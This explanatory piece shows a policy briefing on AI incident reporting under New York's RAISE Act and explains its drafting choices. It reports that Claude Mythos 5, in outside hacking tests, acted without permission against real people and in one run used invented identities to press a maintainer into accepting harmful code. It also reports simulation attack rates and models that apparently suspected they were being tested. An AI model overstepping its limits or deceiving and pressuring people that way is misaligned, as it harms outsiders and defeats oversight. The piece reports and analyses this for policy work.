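> **The RAISE Act covers outside tests but would probably miss an incident like July's.** This is version 1, dated 10 December 2026, of a briefing for DIGIT's guidance on critical safety incidents, which is needed by 1 January 2027. On our reading, the Act would not have required a report of the July 2026 incident, because the model caused no known harm and deceived an outsider, not its developer. We assume that deceiving an outsider does not count as deceiving the developer, and we suggest that your lawyers check this. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on hacking exercises, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted without permission against real people or organisations in 9 of its 43 runs.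 In the worst run, it submitted harmful code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Anthropic also investigated, and called the July conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI's prompt was faulty in some July runs, and it is now tightening its controls. AISI later ran simulations that began after failed attempts at a task. Six of eight models tried a similar attack at least once, and Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs. Anthropic's newer models almost never attacked, either because training improved or because they suspected a test. We estimate a 60% chance (range 40–85%) that a similar incident will become public in 2027, with low confidence because the estimate starts from two cases in one year. DIGIT has three options. The first is to restate the Act's definition, which is simple for developers, but DIGIT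 would probably receive no report of a similar incident. The second is to also state that outside tests count, and invite developers and testers to report unauthorised action against outsiders. This could start on 1 January, but reporting would be voluntary. The third is to also propose a regulation that requires those reports. This would reach unwilling developers, but not by 1 January, and it might make them less willing to allow outside tests. Our view would change if METR, which AISI has asked for an independent review, gave a different account of July, or if a similar incident happened in ordinary use. Our contact details are [telephone number and email address]. A foundation that funds work on catastrophic AI risk paid for this briefing.

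The page follows the one-page layout described earlier, with her calculations, the Act's wording and her other assumptions in an annex. These are the changes she made to the draft paragraph:

| First draft | Why she changed it |
|---|---|
| "escaped from a UK government test" | AISI had allowed internet access, and no model broke out of the test environment. The page gives the conditions instead. |
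| "attacks 60% of the time" | The 60% comes from simulations. The real test had 9 runs out of 43, or 21%. The page gives both, each with its conditions. |
| "even when it is told not to" | This happened in 3 of 25 replays, and the instruction was in the model's notes, not its task prompt. She moved it to the annex. |
| "has admitted" | The word suggests that Anthropic had been hiding something. "Called" is accurate. |
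| "a serious possibility" | Nobody can tell what odds this means. The page has a number, a range and a year. |
| "high confidence that another attack is likely" | It runs confidence and likelihood together, and two cases cannot support high confidence. |
| "the testing loophole" | The Act has no general exemption for tests. What leaves July out is the lack of harm and the identity of the person deceived. |
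| "New York must" | This is advocacy. The page has three options instead, and she can send a recommendation separately if the official asks for one. |

She also left out GPT-6 Astra's 32%, although it is the most striking figure after Mythos 5's. Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fake in 89% of runs, so the figure would need a sentence of explanation, and the page has no room for one. She describes the July conduct only in outline because the official doesn't need the methods to draft a definition, and other people may forward the page.

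The second option mentions testers because the Act requires DIGIT to set up a reporting channel open to the public as well as developers. A testing organisation could therefore use it without any new rule.

### Two objections from the official

Suppose he writes back: "AISI switched off the filters and left the internet on. Surely this was AISI's incident, not the developer's?"

He is partly right. AISI accepted that its choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree", and noted that the models are not on sale in the form it tested. But the set-up can't fully explain the behaviour, because a model overstepped even in some runs where it had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

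Models also behaved differently under similar conditions. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. If the two were equally prone to it and every run were independent, Sol would do this well or better only about 2% of the time. But some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not fully independent, and the evidence for a difference is weaker than it would be if they were. The simulations also support a difference, because Mythos 5 attempted an attack in 60% of them and Sol in 7%.

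She can't tell him how often Mythos 5 would do this in ordinary use. AISI reported no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. He could reasonably leave out tests like this if he wants reports only about products as customers receive them. But if he wants a warning before a model reaches customers, tests are the most likely place to find one, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning shows that it thinks it is in a simulation.

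He also questions whether a report would have been useful: "Nobody was hurt, and AISI published the whole thing within a week. What would a report have told me that the newspapers didn't, apart from adding to a pile of near misses?"

A report would have added very little in July. It might have arrived a few days before AISI's account, and only if AISI had told the developer promptly. The benefit would come from reports of incidents that nobody publishes, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

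If other developers' records are similar to Anthropic's, a duty limited to unauthorised action against real outsiders would bring DIGIT a handful of reports a year. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found the four incidents already mentioned, and no others as severe. But this is one company searching its own records, mostly by automated means, and its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed one of the four. A vaguer duty, such as reporting any "unexpected behaviour", could bring in far more reports.

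She has no evidence on whether a duty would make developers less willing to let outsiders test their models. The Act reduces one drawback of reporting by exempting incident reports from the state's public records law.

Nobody was hurt, but AISI judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert. In the worst run, the harmful code stayed out because the maintainer refused to approve it. She can't estimate how often a maintainer would miss something like that, because neither investigation tested it.
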